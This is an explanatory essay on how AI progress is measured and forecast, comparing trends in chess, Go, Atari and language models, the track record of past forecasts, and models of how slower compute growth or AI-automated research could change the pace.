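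By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remain under smoother scoring. The study tested models on two collections of exam questions as training progressed, measuring both their accuracy and the probability they gave to the correct option. Both began to improve only once the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. The probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the delay. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the length and variety of the words a model produced.

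The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. A jump in a test score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability unless a continuous measure of the same skill also jumps.

### What each scale can compare

The safest scale is the input needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Relabelling the performance axis can't change it, because a program that reaches 2,800 Elo also reaches the equivalent value on the new scale. It also allows comparisons between domains. The compute Stockfish needed to play at a fixed level halved about every 19 months between 2013 and 2021, going by Hippke's rough matches. The amount of play needed to reach a fixed Atari score halved every 10 to 18 months, and the compute needed to reach a fixed language-model loss halved about every eight months.

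These figures don't show how much better the best system has become, or measure progress at a level that no earlier system could reach.

Odds of winning have a clear meaning wherever two systems can compete directly, but they only allow comparisons between players of one game under one set of rules. A 400-point gain implies the same odds against the old program in chess and in Go, but not the same improvement in skill, because games differ in length and in how often they end in a draw.

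Human time can be used to measure any task that people do. Kwa, West and colleagues adopted it for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of test scores was unclear. The measure is useful only where time predicts difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted models' success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

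Measuring performance in money would make it possible to add up gains in unrelated fields. Sinha and colleagues suggest that money is linked to task length, since employers often pay people for their time. But prices depend on supply as well as performance. Stockfish, for example, is free to download even though no person can match it at chess. Felten made a related point about computing power, which had grown ten-billion-fold without making people ten billion times happier.

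### Chess engines on a task-length chart

Chess shows a weakness in using human time as a scale. Epoch AI cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's objection that if METR had chosen chess as its domain, the same kind of analysis would have given chess systems of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Those systems could only play chess, so a chart that included them would have been a poor guide to AI in general.

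A chess program's time horizon depends on whether the task is a whole game or a single move. A tournament game can last several hours, but at 40 moves in two hours, each move takes about three minutes. More time also doesn't make up for a lack of skill. An average player who thought about each move for a week would still lose to Stockfish, so no length of human time corresponds to Stockfish's level, and it can't be plotted on the chart.

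METR can reply that its trend covers general-purpose models on a fixed kind of work, mainly software. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This defence would support the trend within software, but it would also mean that no single horizon describes AI as a whole. Growth rates are easier to compare between domains than horizons are, provided that time predicts difficulty in each domain.

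### The three domains side by side

The table shows the shape of each trend on the scales researchers use most. Slopes against compute include gains from better methods unless otherwise noted. A dash means the record has no usable trend.

| Domain and scale | Against time | Against compute | Against data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, Elo | Linear, 38 points a year | Log-linear, 242 points per tenfold step | – |
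| Chess, playing strength | Exponential, 24% a year | Power law, exponent 0.6 | – |
| Go, Elo | Roughly linear, 84 points a year, with a probable jump at AlphaGo | Log-linear, 246 points per tenfold step | – |
| Go, playing strength | Exponential, 62% a year | Power law, exponent 0.6 | – |
| Hex, Elo | – | Log-linear in training compute at fixed methods, 510 points per tenfold step, then flat at perfect play | – |
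| Atari, median human-normalised score | Exponential, doubling every 12 months | Not separated from data | Power law, exponent 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Atari, frames needed for a fixed score | Exponential fall, halving every 10 to 18 months | – | – |
| Language, loss above the floor | Exponential fall, about 35% a year | Power law at fixed methods, exponent −0.18 | Power law for the part due to limited text, exponent −0.37 |
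| Language, score on one test | S-curve | S-curve | – |
| Language, capability index | Linear, 14 points a year since late 2024 | Log-linear at fixed methods, about 9 points per tenfold step | – |
| Language, task length | Exponential, doubling every 3 to 7 months | Power law, exponent 0.8 to 1.8, or about 0.6 at fixed methods | – |

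## What the trends imply for forecasts

A forecaster can separately estimate the return to an input, the growth of that input and the rate of software progress, then combine them. This takes more work than extending a line on a chart, but it shows which assumption the forecast depends on.

### A forecast from three estimates

On a scale with log-linear returns to compute,

gain per year = r × log₁₀(g) + s

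Here r is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute when methods stay the same, g is the factor by which compute grows each year, and s is the yearly gain from better methods. For a quantity that follows a power law, such as task length, the forecaster applies the same formula to its logarithm.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, language models gain about 9.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute that grows fivefold a year therefore adds 6.4 points a year, and better methods add about 7.1.

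If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 of a tenfold step, it adds 3.7 points a year, 43% less than with fivefold growth. The percentage is the same for any r, because log(2.5)/log(5) is 0.57. How much total progress slows depends on what happens to methods. The table converts index points into task length at five points per doubling.

| Scenario | Points from compute | Points from methods | Total per year | Task length doubles every |
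| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute grows fivefold | 6.4 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 4.4 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, methods improve as before | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 5.6 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, methods slow in proportion | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, methods make up the loss | 3.7 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 4.4 months |

In the last case, better methods would have to make compute about 12 times as effective each year, instead of six times.

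r has to come from models that differ in compute but not in method. The historical figure of about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute already includes gains from better methods, so adding another 7.1 points would count those gains twice and give a forecast of 21 points a year.

The growth of compute has to be forecast separately. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of about 2.2-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs will double each year, unless the runs also get longer. At that rate, a share of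 1% would reach 100% in under seven years. Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030.

### Forecasts for chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their evidence. One computer designed small electric motors, one could play checkers fairly well, and several could handle the basics of chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the prediction, four times as long as they had allowed. Simon and Newell had no computer chess ratings to extrapolate from, because the first program to play complete games appeared that same year.

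The chess master David Levy was more cautious. In 1968 he bet a group of AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. Thompson and colleagues quote him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile.

Later forecasters could use ratings and search depths. Ken Thompson's estimate from the early 1980s implied that a contender for the world title would need 900 to 5,000 times Belle's computing power. At the 38% yearly growth later measured for chess programs, that would take 21 to 26 years, which gives a date between 2003 and 2008. Programs passed the best human rating in 2006, within that range. IBM won its match nine years earlier with a far more expensive machine. The forecast's accuracy was partly luck, because Thompson's estimate left out better software, which sped up progress, and the shrinking gain from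 each extra ply, which slowed it.

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the performance of chess programs in a 1990 book and expected a computer to beat the world champion by 2000. *ComputerChess History*, written after Kasparov had beaten IBM's earlier machine Deep Thought, predicted that he would lose within a few years. Both forecasts were right, but programs were by then close to the top human players, so the forecasts extrapolated only a small further improvement.

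In 1997, Piet Hut suggested that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, and at that rate even a 40-stone gap would have closed in 40 years. Extrapolating that trend would have given a better forecast than Hut's, but it would not have predicted the change of method that made AlphaGo possible.

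### Atari forecasts and their conditions

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored 12 predictions he had published a year earlier. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). He scored 0.22, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%.

Three of the predictions came from extending trends in Atari scores. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% of the human tester's at the end of 2017, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance that the mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. All three came true, and their Brier scores average 0.12. The other nine average 0.26, which is no better than guessing.

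The successful median forecasts depended on a large increase in compute. The agent Ape-X reached a median of 434% with far more compute and frames than earlier agents. Rainbow, the best agent with resources similar to those of 2016, reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari test, told Brundage that at equal compute he would count all three forecasts as false. Brundage's overall score would then have been 0.31, worse than guessing.

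An earlier successful forecast had a similar weakness. In spring 2016, Brundage fitted linear and exponential trends to the median scores and predicted 190% to 250% by the end of the year. New results fell near both ends of that range. But in his later review, he put the best score of 2016 at about 150%, or 250% for an agent whose settings researchers had tuned separately for each game.

The trend in the median was also little help in predicting scores on the hardest games. Brundage gave a 70% chance that an agent would score above 120% on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, and none did so reliably. All his wrong forecasts that year overestimated progress.

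Experts surveyed in 2016 made the opposite mistake about Atari as a whole. AI Impacts' *Atari early* reports that their median forecast was a 10% chance of AI mastering all Atari games by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 standard games in 2020. Rethink Priorities calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the survey's predictions across a range of milestones, about the same as Brundage's.

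### Forecasts for language models

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI and other global risks. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

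| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules tend to predict well.

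A group that followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the results at the end of that year:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
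| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The worst miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters ignored the existing trend or expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores. The group was also much less accurate about revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold.

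More recent forecasts have again been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump looks smaller in light of a reader's comment that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

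In a spring 2026 survey, experts predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best AI at the time could manage 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

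The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to early 2025. At the faster rate since 2023, it would reach almost six hours by the end of 2026. The experts were even more cautious in their longer forecast, giving a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling about every 23 months.

Even forecasters with good records have had to revise their predictions quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, five times the best time horizon when she made the prediction. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her software-engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has shortened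 its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to about four.

### Why the forecasts failed

A change of method can make a trend useless for forecasting within months, as happened with AlphaGo in Go and reasoning models in mathematics. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, shortly before the 2025 survey. Anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have missed most of the year's progress.

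Spending can also change faster than expected. Ape-X and Deep Blue both arrived early because their developers used far more hardware than was usual. A forecast that treats spending separately from the returns on it would not have predicted either decision to spend more, but it could have given a range of dates for different budgets.

Other errors came from tests on which scores were already near the maximum. Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible. Scores near the maximum can also make a forecast impossible to check. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't use those tasks to check whether Cotra's forecast of 24 hours came true.

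A poor choice of scale probably explains part of the panel's error on LiveCodeBench Pro. Scores follow an S-curve, so a rise from 14% to 33% in four years is slower progress than it sounds. On a test with the same slope as WinoGrande, that rise would require less than seven index points a year, half the recent pace, and on a steeper test it would require even less. On a hypothetical test with a slope of four, a year of ordinary progress would raise a score from 12% to 58%.

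These causes can overlap. Reasoning models used a new method, but developers also gave them more compute, and they arrived when several tests were on the steep part of their score curves.

### Why domains progress at different speeds

A program can gain experience most easily when it has a perfect simulator. In chess, Go and Atari, it can play millions of practice games under exactly the same conditions as the real contest. An oil company can't drill a million test wells, and no simulator exactly reproduces the roads a self-driving car has to deal with. The gap between simulated and real roads may be one reason METR found much slower progress in self-driving than in software.

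A clear score helps because training requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. A chess game has a winner, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code. Reinforcement learning is therefore easier in mathematics and programming than in tasks where people disagree about what counts as good work. A clear score also makes progress easier to measure, so the domains with the best records of progress are likely to be ones that suit AI.

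Data is scarcer for language models, which depend on human writing, than for programs that learn by self-play. Developers have partly overcome this shortage by training models on problems with checkable answers, but this works only where such problems exist.

Board games also have a ceiling, which chess programs may be approaching, while task length has no obvious maximum.

Investment can matter more than any of these. Faster growth in compute was the main reason Go ratings rose more than twice as fast as chess ratings, and compute for leading language models has grown faster still. AI companies can pay for that compute because they expect to sell the results, whereas a better chess program earns very little.

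### Is chess a fair guide to general AI?

Christiano proposed his matches between old and new chess programs because he wanted to know how much AI would improve if AI systems did much of the research. He wrote that chess had an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance, though it was not the most relevant domain.

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that chess's long history and smooth record are the result of selection. A domain has both only if progress was slow enough to leave something to do and no breakthrough solved it at once. Some problems improve almost entirely through hardware, while for others a single paper cuts the required compute by 20 orders of magnitude. Chess was chosen because it is easy to measure, so its record provides little evidence of where general AI falls between these extremes.

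Christiano replied that he knew of very few breakthroughs of that size in problems people already cared about. He pointed out that machine learning, like chess programming, advances through many small tricks. He accepted that researchers had started early on board games because there was an obvious way to begin, but he thought the main difference from a field such as image recognition was that chess had cleaner data. Chess kept the same measure of performance, while image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks. He argued that someone who studies several imperfect examples should still forecast better than someone who rejects them all.

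A commenter credited new hardware and neural networks for the gains in Go. Christiano replied that improvements to neural networks are probably related to other software improvements, but not identical to them.

Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Log-linear returns, the main pattern in chess, also appear in Hex and on the capabilities index, so the chess record was useful for predicting the shape of returns. But the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell more than twice as fast in language models as in chess, so chess was a poor guide to the speed of progress. The chess record also did not predict AlphaGo, although Go is a board game too.

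A fairer way to test the selection argument would be to choose domains before looking at their records. Grace's study of six areas comes closer to this than a study of any single game, but she could only use areas where someone had kept good data. Forecasters no longer need to rely on chess to predict the progress of language models, because they now have several years of data on the models themselves.

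### Would slower growth in compute slow progress?

Thompson and colleagues argue that steady progress has required exponential growth in compute, which was affordable while chips were rapidly getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, each 242-point gain in chess will cost ten times as much as the last, and they expect progress in many fields to slow as a result. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised similar doubts about language models. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, for example, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

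This argument leaves open what happens to software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that software would slow as well, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is how much more effective better methods make it. Methods improve according to

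growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute used for experiments. The better the methods already are, the harder it becomes to improve them, so A can keep growing at a steady rate only if E grows too. The two terms on the right must then grow in step, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experiments and training both get a fixed share of the research budget, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This is the case where methods slow in proportion in the table at the start of this section.

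Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, and a single exponent fitted both families well (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how the developers divided compute between model size and training text). The largest models fell slightly below the fitted line. They did not test whether research depends on compute, which is the assumption that matters most here.

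They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them would happen after compute growth slows.

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on these dates. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, but it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, even though training compute kept growing fivefold a year. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027, before the planned slowdown begins. METR cannot yet reliably measure a horizon that long. The faster pace could still fit the model if companies'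 spending on experiments grew faster than their spending on training.

The opposing argument is that AI can do the research itself. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research. In an appendix, they consider a version in which both matter. If compute and labour matter equally, and the growth of compute for experiments falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, research labour would have to grow twice as much each year as before to keep methods improving at the old rate. Companies can't hire people that fast, but they might be able to run enough AI systems as researchers, if they have the compute to spare.

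*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this kind of feedback. Its capability scale runs from an "Automated Coder" at 0 to a system that surpasses human scientists in every field at 1. AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. For capability F and research compute x, the pace of progress is

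dF/dt = θ × e^(ρF) × √x

The pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. But ρ is set so that, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With compute doubling every six months, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Slower growth in compute matters much less in the feedback model than in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the time needed to cover the whole scale in the feedback model would rise from 18 months to about 22 or 23. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress that took 18 months would take 36. Even with no growth in compute, covering the whole scale in the feedback model would take about 32 months, and the second half would still go three times as fast as the first.

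However, the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The closest evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to researchers working with AI. This explanation favours the feedback model, but METR did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments as the cause, only in compute for training. Whitfill and colleagues' model includes both.

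The capabilities index can't settle the dispute yet, because the slowdown that the two sides disagree about has not reached the largest training runs. These kept growing fivefold, and the index kept rising by about 14 points a year, after growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Large data centres take about two years to build, so forecasters will have some warning of a slowdown. If training and experimental compute both grow more slowly and the index keeps rising at the same rate, software improvements are compensating for the slower growth in compute. If the index's rise slows to about eight points a year, Whitfill and colleagues' model will have passed its most important test.
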